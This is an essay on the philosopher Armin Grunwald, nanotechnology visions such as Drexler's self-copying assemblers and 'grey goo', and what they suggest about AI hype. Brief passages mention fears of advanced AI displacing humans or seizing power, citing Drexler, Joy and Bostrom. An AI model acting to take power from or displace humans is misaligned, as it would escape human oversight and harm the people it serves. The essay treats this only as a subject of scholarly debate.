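# Armin Grunwald on nanotechnology visions and what they teach about AI hype

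## The promises and fears of nanotechnology, 1986 to the mid-2000s

Armin Grunwald is a German philosopher of technology who trained as a theoretical physicist and worked in the software industry before turning to philosophy. Since October 1999 he has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, the largest German institute in its field. Since 2002 he has also headed the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises the federal parliament. He holds a chair in the philosophy and ethics of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and is due to retire in 2027.

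Technology assessment is research on the possible consequences of a technology, done to advise parliaments, governments and the public. It began in the United States Congress as a practical service to legislators, and the theory came later. In Germany, the Bundestag chooses TAB's topics, TAB's researchers work on them with scientific independence, and the parliament receives a set of options instead of a single recommendation. In *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (2026), an interview by Giovanni Frigo, Grunwald likens the job to drawing maps of the future that show several roads and the costs and conflicts along each. He leaves the choice of road to politicians and the public.

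Nanotechnology was hard to map in this way. The word covers work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), a range in which quantum effects increasingly shape how matter behaves. Around 2000 most of this work was still laboratory research, but people were already arguing about whether it would end scarcity or wipe out humanity. Much of that argument goes back to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

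### Drexler's assembler and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described a machine he called an assembler, a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape whose pattern sets the arm's movements. Conveyors bring up small groups of atoms, the arm moves each group into place, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Drexler was confident in the idea because ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in living cells, already build complicated things from simple molecules by following coded instructions. He reasoned that if cells can do this with soft, moist protein, engineers should be able to do it with better materials and make a far wider range of products.

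Drexler put the speed of an assembler's arm at a million atoms per second. Fast enzymes process almost that many molecules per second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one can swing about fifty million times faster. By his reckoning, a fly contains about a million atoms for every second since the dinosaurs were young, so a single arm would need all that time to build one. The whole promise of abundance therefore depended on self-copying. An assembler that first made more assemblers would soon supply them by the ton, and these could then make computers, chairs or a rocket engine grown in a vat.

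Drexler calculated how fast the copying would go. A complete system, with several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a small computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. He assumed a billion, to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, such a system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly as long as a bacterium takes. Each copy would make copies too, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, it would have doubled 36 times, giving 2^36, or about 68.7 billion systems, whereas the original working alone would have made 36 copies.

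In less than a day, Drexler continued, the replicators would weigh a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. These figures are correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the replicators would reach a metric ton after 66 doublings (some 18 hours) and the mass of the Earth after 138 (some 38 hours). He allowed another four hours for them to exceed the mass of the Sun and all the planets, but starting from the mass of the Earth, this would take closer to five. As he noted, the bottle of chemicals in which the replicators float would have run dry long before any of this happened.

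Grey goo is the feared result of uncontained replicators. Drexler imagined replicators that run on sunlight or common fuels and build themselves from ordinary materials, as plants and bacteria do, but with better parts. Early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines, and he thought early replicators could beat modern organisms for the same reason. He warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. The few people who then followed the subject called this "gray goo", a put-down meant to suggest that the winning replicators might be less interesting than crabgrass. To prevent accidents, Drexler proposed replicators that compare several copies of their own instructions and so resist mutation. He had less to offer against misuse by governments. He wrote that devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would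 take rare isotopes and masses of exotic hardware, whereas doing so with replicators would take only a single speck made of ordinary elements.

Drexler opens the same chapter by naming replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth, and he warns that advanced AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace us. Popular retellings tended to focus on the arithmetic. In October 1987, the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! repeated the figures of 15 minutes and 68 billion, with air or mud as the raw material.

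### Bill Joy's warning

In the 1990s most chemists still knew little about these ideas. The wider public learned of them in April 2000, when Wired magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy's background made him an unlikely alarmist. The Register (2000), which recommended the essay as "scary stuff", introduced him as the developer of Berkeley Unix and a co-designer of Sun's processors.

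Joy's argument concerned genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. The weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century needed large installations and scarce materials, so in practice only states could build them. The new technologies would need mainly knowledge, and Joy wrote, in a text reposted by the American farm-policy institute IATP, that accidents and abuses were therefore "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". Because the products might copy themselves, a single release could be enough. Joy thought there was too little time to build shields against these technologies, and that developing the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He therefore wanted people to stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and to accept limits on the search for certain kinds of knowledge. In follow-up articles and talks, which Dixon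 reported in *Manifest Technology*, he pressed for a broad public discussion that might lead to voluntary relinquishment.

The robotics part of Joy's warning concerned machine intelligence. Forecasts in two recent books had alarmed him. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected ordinary computer processors to overtake the human brain in complexity around 2020, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to reach the human level by 2040. Joy also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about people who come to depend on machines so heavily that they can no longer switch them off. The Register complained that sensationalists had pounced on that one extract, but it was part of Joy's argument. Joy in 2000, like Drexler in 1986, counted machines that surpass and displace human beings among the dangers.

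Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy within months that these developments were inevitable and should be met with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, credited Joy with courage but called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Others objected that the machines were impossible, but neither Kurzweil nor More made that argument to Joy.

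In Germany, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed a slightly shortened translation of Joy's essay on 6 June 2000 in its culture pages, where co-editor Frank Schirrmacher gave the American visionaries a lot of space. This infuriated Peter Brödner, a researcher at the Institut Arbeit und Technik in Gelsenkirchen. In *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens* ("The Gospel of Robo Sapiens"), Brödner (2001) called Joy's demand a panic reaction to visions that nobody could realise for a long time to come. He wrote that Joy had accepted the nanotechnological revolution without reservation and added nothing of substance, so the prophet of doom depended entirely on the prophets of salvation. Brödner doubted the visions partly because Drexler's descriptions of self-copying nanocomputers were too vague for anyone to judge whether they could work, which was a fair complaint. He also thought the results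 of artificial intelligence were so pitiful that its dangers needed no discussion, a judgement that now looks mistaken.

### The worry about a moratorium

Scientists and officials had a more practical fear, that Joy's essay would harm the field whether or not he was right. Consumers had recently turned against genetically modified food, and people in research policy remembered it. Christopher Coenen, who observed the debate closely while working at TAB, describes in *Nanofuturismus* (2004) the concern that a moratorium might stop nanotechnology altogether, or that the public would resist it as it had resisted earlier technologies. Joy's essay and the campaigns of the ETC Group, a non-governmental organisation, both contributed to this concern, though the ETC Group was mostly worried about nanoparticles, which are very small particles that do not replicate themselves.

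The grey goo scenario kept coming back. Michael Crichton based his thriller *Prey* (2002) on it. In the summer of 2003, Prince Charles called for scientists to examine the possible dangers of a future nanotechnology, and the British mass media responded by reviving Joy's apocalypse. His call also usefully prompted research meant to put the debate on a more factual footing. One of the first results, a British survey cited by Coenen, found that most people knew little about nanotechnology and that the horror stories had barely affected their opinion of it. So at least in Britain, the fear of a public panic seems to have been much greater than any actual panic.

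### Public money and the same visions

Governments, meanwhile, were promoting nanotechnology's promises. President Clinton's White House announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 with a press release headed "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". Six months later, the programme's founding report predicted an effect on health, wealth and lives at least as great as that of microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined. TAB's *Nanotechnology*, a retrospective from about 2011, shows that the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley had made the same prediction in nearly the same words in 1999. Smalley was also one of Drexler's most important critics. Respected chemists were thus making large promises of their own, and the official promise was not simply borrowed from *Engines of Creation*.

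Schummer's *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* (2004) shows the awkward position of working scientists. Funders wanted to hear about "societal implications", which researchers could only promise, and Drexler's framework was already available. Chemists openly distanced themselves from him and then used a more modest version of his vision to introduce their own projects. George Whitesides, for example, wrote that the assembler was not a workable strategy and that grey goo was nothing to fear for the foreseeable future, but he allowed that self-copying chemical systems might emerge one day and would be an incredible accomplishment. University press offices were less restrained. Schummer collected headlines in which Harvard, Houston and the University of California, Los Angeles each claimed a leading part in the nanotechnology revolution.

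*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge for the National Science Foundation in 2002, was the most ambitious of the official documents. It is usually called the NBIC report, after the four fields it expected to merge: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The report's reasoning was that matter is unified at the nanoscale, so control at that scale would bring the sciences together. Roco and Bainbridge hoped for a "new renaissance" and a golden age of world peace and universal prosperity within the twenty-first century. According to Coenen, the US administration saw the enthusiasm as a way to promote the technology. It wanted "hope and hype" to draw young people into science and keep politicians and investors interested. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann said at the time that a field that uses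 visions to win funding "invites the company of visionaries". TAB's later review warns that the strategy risks disappointing people when the expectations prove too high, and encouraging interest in dark versions of the same future.

### Drexler against Smalley

In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley on whether assemblers are possible. Smalley mainly argued that an assembler could not control a chemical reaction, because many atoms move at once, not only the two that are to bond, and a machine that steered all of them would need more "fingers" than fit at that scale. If Drexler meant to rely on something like enzymes instead, his machines would have to work in water and could not make most of the materials he had promised. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said enzymes and ribosomes prove that molecular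 machinery can bring reactive molecules together without gripping every atom, and he saw no reason why a programmed mechanical device could not, without water, hold whole molecules in position so that they react by ordinary chemistry.

Neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute. Smalley had shown that an assembler would be much harder to build than the picture of a tiny robot arm suggests, but not that it was impossible. Drexler could point to biology as proof of the principle, but he had no device to show. The tone got worse as they went on. Smalley was worried that so many students believed in grey goo, and he ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

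Congress dealt with the dispute by changing a phrase in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed that same December. Earlier drafts had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" is feasible. The final text replaced this with "molecular self-assembly", a process that chemists already knew to work, and Drexler's supporters complained that the change made the study pointless. A representative of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, was pleased that politicians were not taking Drexler's ideas seriously. Congress had not dismissed them entirely, however, since the Act also ordered a study on responsible development that was to consider what might happen if self-copying machines got out into nature.

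### How the debate cooled

In 2004 Drexler himself moved away from the self-copying machines he had made famous. A paper he published that June with Chris Phoenix, announced in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), argued that molecular manufacturing does not need such machines, though both the abundance and the grey goo he described in 1986 had depended on them. He now described a desktop factory instead. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he regretted not describing it that way sooner, since a bulky box with a fan and small rubber feet scares nobody. He now thought the main danger was what people would deliberately do with such factories under economic and military competition.

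In Germany, TAB, headed by Grunwald, had finished its own report on nanotechnology in November 2003. Only two of its ten chapters discuss the long-range visions. The report recommends studying, among other things, whether Drexler's ideas are technically feasible and how far they had shaped German opinion. Coenen, one of the report's authors, warned that if experts published a difficult study of the assembler, the public might notice only that experts were studying it.

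In a motion of 5 May 2004, the governing Social Democrats and Greens in the Bundestag asked that critical discussion of futuristic visions "of salvation and horror" become an important part of public information on nanotechnology. In the debate the next day, opposition members also worried that the horror stories could endanger the field. That January, the research ministry had sent an exhibition lorry, the nanoTruck, around the country with a brochure that explained Drexler's ideas and Smalley's objections to them.

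By then attention was shifting to particles. Schummer noticed a small but growing number of toxicologists and environmental scientists who took the "implications" of nanotechnology to mean only risks to health and the environment. Companies were putting nanomaterials into everyday goods, and some could escape during production or use. Dust that stays stable in the body may reach the smallest air sacs of the lungs and cause inflammation, chronic disease and possibly cancer. TAB reported in its retrospective that nobody could yet say which nanomaterials, in which form, carried which risk. But people knew how to investigate these risks, unlike the risk of grey goo. Grunwald and his ITAS colleague Peter Hocke later discussed whether this shift was a normalisation, in which nanotechnology became one more technology whose risks toxicologists measure and authorities regulate.

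## Why Grunwald takes unrealistic visions seriously

In May 2009 two philosophers, Alfred Nordmann of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Arie Rip of the University of Twente, complained in *Nature Nanotechnology* that ethical debate about the field had become too speculative. Ethicists who had once lagged behind the research were now too far ahead of it. One of their examples, according to Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009), was an implant that reads thoughts. Even if engineers can make one, nobody knows how the brain would react to it or where in the brain to look for a thought. Meanwhile, many nanoethicists gave little thought to deep brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease and which can affect a patient's personality.

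Nordmann had made the wider case two years earlier. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised both supporters and opponents of human enhancement for making an incredible future look credible before approving of it or condemning it. *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about his argument, describes how writers move from "if" to "then". A writer starts with "if molecular nanotechnology is possible", works out what would follow, and soon treats the consequences as a pressing problem, losing sight of the condition. Nordmann also called ethical concern "a scarce resource" and wanted it directed at developments already under way. Critics came to use the term "speculative nanoethics" for ethical debate about nanotechnologies that do not exist and may never exist.

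Grunwald had already raised much the same objection himself in *Ethische Aspekte der Nanotechnologie* ("Ethical Aspects of Nanotechnology"), a survey of June 2004. He granted that ethical reflection uses resources that other subjects may need, and that there should be some evidence for a vision before anyone spends them on it. He still thought the visions worth studying, because they can change the public mood, and with it research funding, whether or not they are sound. People can also learn something about themselves from these visions. And technical progress has sometimes gone far beyond sober forecasts, so a society does well to start thinking about unlikely cases before they arise. In 2004, the chance that a vision might come true was still one of his reasons for taking it seriously.

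### Present futures

Grunwald came to rely most on an argument about what anyone can know of the future. He published it in 2006 and reprinted it in his essay collection *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* (2012) ("Technology Futures as a Medium of Debates about the Future and of Shaping Technology").

Nobody can observe the future; people can only make statements about it in the present. A prophet gives no reasons, so listeners learn only that someone now claims something. A forecaster gives reasons, such as a trend or a law of nature, but has only today's knowledge and cannot know what scientists will find out tomorrow. The forecaster must also decide which facts matter, and can defend that choice only by present standards. Forecasting that today's knowledge will still hold doesn't solve the problem, because that forecast would need another forecast to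 support it, and so on without end.

Grunwald concludes that people have to judge a statement about the future by its grounds, since they cannot yet know whether it will come true. Some grounds are established knowledge, some are estimates that knowledge supports, such as population forecasts, and some are bare assumptions, such as that no comet will hit the Earth. His later essay *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* puts the point in terms from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People can study only "present futures", which are futures as people imagine them today, and not the "future present", which is what will actually happen.

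This is sound advice for comparing forecasts before their date arrives. But Grunwald goes too far when he also claims that we can learn nothing about a future present from predictive statements. A weather forecast is based on today's measurements, but it is about tomorrow, and we can check tomorrow whether it was right. Grunwald says in a footnote that the same limit applies to statements about the past, yet hardly anyone would conclude that historians write only about the present.

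Because of this argument, Grunwald pays close attention to the grammar of these visions. Drexler wrote that assemblers "will be able to make virtually anything", as if he were reporting facts. The title of Joy's essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", presupposes that the future doesn't need us and leaves only the reason open. Joy's text is far more tentative, and Grunwald suspects that the title caused most of the alarm. He also found a contradiction in the NBIC report. Its editors wrote that a new renaissance will happen, then discussed what would follow if politicians failed to support it, which would make no difference if the future were already fixed.

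### What the assembler did without existing

Grunwald calls visions like Drexler's techno-visionary futures. He describes them as set some decades ahead and promising a revolution in culture and behaviour as well as in technology. They assume techno-determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and people can only adapt. The people who write them are mostly scientists, science writers and science managers, who offer milestones or roadmaps to distinguish their work from science fiction. These visions are highly uncertain and fiercely disputed.

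Drexler's assembler fits most of this description. His comparison with ribosomes and his calculations about self-copying served as a roadmap, and the dispute with Smalley was severe. Determinism fits less well, because Drexler also proposed safeguards, which make sense only if people have some choice.

Grunwald treats the assembler as the prime example of a vision that shaped its own time without coming any closer to reality. He says it considerably influenced the rise of nanotechnology as a research field, Joy's warning, the NBIC movement and public funding. He cites the American programme's slogan, "Shaping the World Atom by Atom", as evidence of its influence on funding.

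The slogan shows that officials liked Drexler's imagery, but not that Congress would have spent less without him, since Smalley was also making large promises. Coenen wrote more cautiously that Drexler's ideas had "some" influence on how the United States planned its programme. Martin Sand, a philosopher at Delft, agrees with Grunwald that Drexler's vision affected research policy. But Sand (2019), in *On "not having a future"*, also draws on the historian Patrick McCray, who described how Drexler and others like him founded institutes and raised money from investors, rich entrepreneurs and curious citizens. So some of the influence that Grunwald credits to the vision probably came from the campaign to promote it.

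The case for an effect on public opinion is weaker still. The British survey that Coenen cited found that the horror stories had barely affected what people thought of nanotechnology, and Grunwald writes only that people in the early debate feared resistance. His claim about the order in which experts' worries arose is better supported. He notes that Joy's warning of a remote catastrophe set off an international discussion of risk within months, and that the much more concrete risks of nanoparticles got wide attention only afterwards. If that is right, a speculative debate helped bring about the practical one that Nordmann and Rip wanted.

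Grunwald's better example of money spent on a vision is the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It was meant to open the way to an almost endless supply of nuclear energy and cost about seven billion Deutsche Mark. The builders finished it, but it never produced any electricity because support for nuclear power had collapsed, especially after the Chernobyl disaster. The money was certainly spent, but Kalkar failed for lack of public support, so it isn't evidence of what an impossible vision does.

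Visions may also backfire on the people who promote them. Grunwald points out that the Renaissance produced Leonardo but also brought the sack of Rome, peasant wars and wars of religion, so readers might well dread the announcement of another one. Large promises can also lead to disappointment, which can damage trust in science as a whole if it happens repeatedly.

### Vision assessment, tried on the assembler

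Grunwald's proposal for dealing with visions of technology is vision assessment, which he divides into analysis, evaluation and what he calls vision management. He described it as a rough sketch that case studies would have to turn into a method, and the assembler would be a good case to start with.

The analyst separates what is known in the vision from what is estimated or assumed. Ribosomes are known to build proteins from coded instructions. Drexler's claim that a programmed machine could do something similar without water, and with many more materials, is an estimate, and Smalley disputed it. The grey goo scenario further assumes that such machines would copy themselves outside a laboratory. The analyst also asks what values the vision contains (here the wish to end scarcity), which groups promote it, and what they stand to gain.

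Evaluation then compares the values with accepted ethical standards and ranks the claims by plausibility and evidence, so the method does consider feasibility. On the evidence available in 2003, an honest evaluator would have reported that nobody had shown the assembler to be possible or impossible. Grunwald said nearly that in his 2006 essay, where he wrote that Smalley had found serious problems but that Smalley's objection held only on the basis of present knowledge. In the later essay Grunwald writes that the idea "was proven to be not feasible", and cites a 2001 article by Smalley. That wording is too strong, because Drexler answered Smalley in 2003 and the dispute stayed open. It also breaks Grunwald's own rule about present knowledge. He does not need the stronger claim, since the assembler could influence funding whether or not anyone could build it.

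The remaining step, management, means advising the public, the media, politicians and scientists on how to use a vision sensibly, above all by presenting alternatives to it. Drexler's 2004 desktop factory, which needs no self-copying machines, would have been a useful alternative if it had appeared a few years earlier. Grunwald also wanted people with opposing views to meet in workshops and make one another's premises explicit. The letters between Drexler and Smalley did some of that, though they ended with Smalley accusing Drexler of frightening children.

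### His answer to Nordmann and Rip

Grunwald replied to his critics point by point in 2010, and the 2012 collection contains a German version. Nordmann and Rip had said that most nanoethics was too futuristic. Grunwald objected that they had no count to support this and had overlooked a good deal of work on nanoparticles and what nanotechnology might mean for poor countries.

Grunwald conceded the critics' main charge, that speculative ethicists often pile up conditions: a technology may arrive, it may lead to a product, and the product may affect society. The opposite is often just as possible at each stage, and advice based only on possibility is worthless. But he did not think ethicists should wait for certainty. The British scholar David Collingridge had described the dilemma in 1980: while a technology is young, people can still steer it but don't know enough to do so, and by the time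 they know enough, it is hard to change.

Nordmann and Rip also feared that invented problems would harm real research. Grunwald replied that nobody knows in advance which worries are justified. He also thought his critics wrongly assumed that the resources for this work were fixed. The visions had increased them by attracting people from outside applied ethics, including philosophers of mind and of technology.

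Grunwald's reply about resources is weaker than he believed. He gave no more figures than his critics had, and more philosophers would not give parliaments more time. In 2004 he had treated resources as limited. His reply about worries also fits badly with vision assessment, which requires that people can tell sound worries from unsound ones beforehand, at least to some degree. If they can, Nordmann and Rip may fairly ask ethicists to drop the least plausible worries.

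Grunwald and Nordmann were closer than the polemics suggest. In *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, Nordmann (2008) explained with some sympathy that Grunwald wanted people to state openly the assumptions about history behind their forecasts. Nordmann preferred to stop talking about nanotechnology's future and to treat it as an expansion into molecular-scale space that is happening now. Grunwald thought this image would mislead in other ways. He kept the word "future" and used it to mean present ideas about what may come. Like Nordmann and Rip, he demanded that people examine the quality of the promises.

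### *Responsible Nanobiotechnology*

Grunwald brought these threads together in *Responsible Nanobiotechnology* (2012). The book opens with chapters on ethics, technology and risk, then covers synthetic nanoparticles, the creation of artificial life, animal enhancement and human enhancement. It ends with a chapter on what he calls explorative nanophilosophy, followed by a chapter of conclusions.

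Nanoparticles were the practical end of this range, and Grunwald had worked out the ethical questions about them in the 2004 survey. It is the job of toxicologists and environmental chemists to find out whether particles harm lungs or rivers. Grunwald wrote that ethics is needed when people must decide what to do before the answers are known. The ETC Group had called for a moratorium, which the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad prognosis would also seem to require. People who argued for a moratorium often had asbestos in mind, where ignorance of the long-term effects had led to disaster. But the benefits of nanoparticles were fairly concrete, while the risks were still hypothetical. Grunwald asked whether the precautionary principle (acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof) applied here or would be excessive, and whether experience with new chemicals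 and medicines could help. He did not choose. In his view, ethicists can clarify what follows from which values, but the decision belongs to society and its institutions.

Artificial life and human enhancement were different because there was little to regulate yet. Grunwald thought early reflection on them should clarify concepts, such as the line between living things and machines, and identify which rights might be at stake.

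Grunwald (2007) gave an example of this in *Wir sind die Roboter* ("We Are the Robots"), a lecture in Berlin that November. He told his audience that the NBIC report had left him agitated and indignant for days, and that its opening pages showed an unbelievable faith in technology. He still spent most of the evening on the questions it raised. He said that an engineer who managed to copy the human eye would patent the copy and call it version 1.0, and that version 2.0 might see in the dark. He asked what would happen to people who refused such improvements, and whether ageing is a disease. His audiences usually felt uneasy at this point, and he asked them what arguments lay behind the unease, since people had been adapting the world to their needs for centuries and it was not obvious why they should stop at their own bodies. He gave hardly any answers. He said the technologies would not be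 available in the next few years, so people had time to think and should use it.

Nordmann could have cited Grunwald's story about the eye as a typical "if". But Grunwald stated the condition that engineers would first have to make a copy that works as well as the original, and he didn't use the story to draw a rule about how to act now.

In the chapter on explorative nanophilosophy, Grunwald's main claim was that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, provided someone checks how much knowledge it contains, but that it never counts as applied ethics. Applied ethics helps people decide, for instance, whether to label nanoparticles in food. The more speculative the subject, Grunwald argued, the less a philosopher can tell anyone what to do about it. Philosophers can still prepare concepts for a later debate and help people understand the present better. The debate about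 enhancement, for example, had drawn attention to doping in sport and in everyday life.

This answers much of Nordmann's complaint, but speculation is hard to keep out of decisions. Grunwald himself mentions the debate about embryonic stem cells, in which people weighed the protection of embryos against uncertain hopes of cures in ten or fifteen years. Still, Nordmann seems to have been content with the book. In an endorsement on the publisher's page he called it "sober and substantial", though endorsements are usually favorable.

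### From consequences to interpretation

In 2004 Grunwald found hardly any ethical questions about nanotechnology that were really new. Fairness, risk and the boundary between people and machines were familiar subjects, and the only new thing was that they met in one field. He saw no need for a separate discipline of "nanoethics". Ferrari, a colleague of his at ITAS, was harsher about what the discipline had produced. In *From Nanoethics to the Normativity of Technological Visions* (2013), she reported that many authors found the debate boring, a checklist of issues common to other technologies. She wanted ethicists to study the effects visions have in the present.

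Grunwald moved in the same direction in his later work, which adds hermeneutic analysis to technology assessment. This means interpreting a vision for what it reveals about the people and the time that produced it. He asks why people discuss a technology in one way and not another, what meaning they give it, and what part films and works of art play in this. He admits that we learn hardly anything about the future itself from such an analysis.

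Sand supports this approach but thinks its practitioners have looked at too few people. They have mostly studied the visions of well-off, highly educated men from the Northern Hemisphere, including Drexler, and have made those visions more influential by studying them. Sand recalls a 1977 meeting of space enthusiasts in Los Angeles where unemployed workers stood outside with signs demanding jobs on Earth, and nobody assessed the workers' vision of the future. His criticism is close to Nordmann's charge that scholarly attention makes a vision more credible, and Grunwald has no full answer to that charge.

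Interpreting a warning also doesn't establish whether it is true. Grunwald discusses Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* of 1962, which described a future without birds. In his account, that future did not arrive because the book moved society to ban the pesticide DDT. He uses the case to show that a picture of the future can do good without being a correct prediction. But Carson's warning deserved its effect because DDT was killing birds, which biologists had to establish. Grunwald can point out that catastrophes like grey goo are familiar from science fiction, and that the fear of machines taking over has long accompanied technical progress. A parliament deciding on a moratorium would still need a chemist to say whether such a catastrophe is possible.

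## What Grunwald says about hopes and fears for AI

Grunwald came to AI through his work on robots and human enhancement. Grunwald (2024), in *Publications*, lists a 2003 article on robots as fellow inhabitants of our future world, but most of the titles about AI and digitalisation are from 2017 or later. They include *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("The Inferior Human", 2018), a book for general readers on the future of humanity in the face of algorithms, AI and robots, which ends with a chapter called "The Superior Human".

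On 9 July 2019, Grunwald gave a lecture on the same theme to about 170 people at the Catholic Academy in Munich, which printed it the following year as *Digitale Aufrüstung des Gehirns* ("Digitally Upgrading the Brain") (Grunwald 2020). At the time, more than three years before ChatGPT, DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and OpenAI had released the smaller versions of GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs.

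### Salvation through technology

People normally treat technology as a means to ends they set themselves, such as easier work or better health. In the lecture, Grunwald described a newer view. Futurists like Ray Kurzweil, some Silicon Valley visionaries and the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, see a technically perfect civilisation as the goal of history. Grunwald called this view eschatological, a term from the theological doctrine of the last things, because its supporters expect technology to redeem them from the defects of human existence.

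Grunwald saw two waves of this thinking. The first began around 2000 with human enhancement, whose supporters imagined chips that back up a person's memories or record everything the eye sees, and eventually a merger of people and machines. He found ethical questions here but nothing religious, as long as the chip serves a purpose of the wearer. The religious element enters when people see such devices as the start of humanity's gradual abdication. In the later wave, which he linked to AI and robots, the visionaries want to replace people with machines rather than upgrade them.

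Grunwald illustrated the later wave with three stories that circulate in the media. In one, a digital teacher with endless patience talks to thirty pupils at once, each about something different. In another, a digital judge knows every file in legal history and has no moods. In the third, a political machine, authorised by the Bundestag and bound by its ethical guidelines, takes a few seconds to work out the best possible law from all of society's data. He thought all three failed to capture what teaching, law and politics are. People who tell these stories start from the fact that algorithms already do many things better than people, assume that they will soon do everything better, and conclude that people should step aside.

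He also pointed to outward signs of religion. Companies present new devices in temple-like halls, and the presenter behaves like a messiah bringing the faithful what they have been waiting for. Salvation by technology is also attractive because people can make it themselves, without depending on the grace of a God. Grunwald suspected that visions of this kind were filling a gap left by the loss of religious ties, and he told his Catholic audience that the churches had good arguments against these visions.

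Calling the hope for a technological paradise religious doesn't refute it, but Grunwald also gave a separate reason to reject it. For two hundred years, technical progress has brought unintended side effects, such as climate change, along with its benefits. Anyone who promises paradise has to explain how this will stop, and he found no such explanation. This is a fair demand to make of optimists, but it doesn't answer people who fear AI, since a long record of unintended harm is a reason to worry. The lecture hardly deals with these people. Grunwald mentioned those who fear for their jobs or expect to lose control of the machines, then said he would concentrate on those who welcome being replaced. He named the philosopher Nick Bostrom alongside Kurzweil as a source of the idea of a "singularity", in which AI takes power and people have only a minor role. But Bostrom's best-known book, *Superintelligence*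 (2014), is mostly about how such a takeover could end in disaster and how to prevent it.

### Are the machines better?

According to Grunwald, stories about AI replacing people get much of their appeal from portraying human teachers, judges and politicians as tired, moody, biased or corrupt, and algorithms as objective and incorruptible. He granted that people often do fail, sometimes catastrophically. But he argued that it is a mistake to compare people and algorithms as if both were machines, the way children compare cars in a card game by speed and power. On those terms, people have already lost to the pocket calculator, and he thought it quite possible that algorithms and robots would one day win every such comparison.

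Grunwald cared about the part of human life where comparing people with machines makes no sense. In his view, a good judge does more than carry out rules, because she must weigh them carefully to do justice to an individual case. An ethics algorithm, he argued, would not reflect on the difference between what is and what ought to be. He thought people would destroy love, trust and solidarity by turning them into technical functions. He also said that digital technology cannot debate the meaning of justice, invent utopian futures or understand people with empathy.

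Grunwald's claims about debate and invention now look wrong, at least as claims about performance, because anyone can ask a chatbot to argue about justice or sketch a utopia and get a competent answer. He could reply that the chatbot understands nothing of what it writes, but in the lecture he asserts this without arguing for it. His point about the judge is stronger. A defendant may want a human to decide the case even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, because he also wants a person to be accountable for the verdict.

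Grunwald also argued that it is trivial for a technology to do something better than people, since otherwise nobody would need it. He told his audience that saying the future belongs to digital technology because it is better is like saying the future belongs to the spade because it digs better than a hand. This is a good reply to anyone who draws large conclusions from a chess computer, but a much weaker one to the visionaries, who predict a machine that does nearly everything better than people, including deciding which tasks to do.

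### Who is responsible for progress

Grunwald said that public debate portrays digitalisation as a high-speed train that nobody can stop or steer. He considered this techno-determinism and answered that people, rather than some mysterious force, invent, build and use digital technology. These people work for companies, public institutions or secret services, and they have their own interests.

As evidence, Grunwald said that people write every line of code. This was already misleading in 2019, because much of what a neural network does comes from training on data rather than from code written by programmers. It is now false, because AI systems write a great deal of code. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because people still decide to build and use these systems.

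If nobody steers technological development, nobody has to answer for where it leads. This point is mostly implicit in the lecture. The title of an article Grunwald published in 2017 is blunter, referring to the "disposal of responsibility" and people's quiet pleasure in their own marginalisation. He returned to the subject in the January 2026 interview, by which time AI agents could work on programming tasks for hours without help. He and Frigo discuss the claim that "there is no alternative", which Grunwald calls a widespread syndrome. He thinks technology assessment can be subversive when it shows that alternatives exist, because this reveals that the claim is biased or serves somebody's interests.

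In the same interview, he sees a remnant of determinism among the engineers and ethicists who want to build good values into technology from the start. He supports their effort but doubts that it can prevent harmful side effects, because people will use a product in ways its designers never expected. An AI system developed for justifiable purposes may still have consequences that nobody would defend.

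Grunwald directs his charge of determinism mainly at the hopes for AI and at public debate in general. He attributes both the fascination and the unease about AI to language. When people say that robots think, that algorithms learn or that a drone decides over life and death, he argues, they give a calculation the dignity of a person. In his view, the programs only process data by rules that people have made for their own ends.

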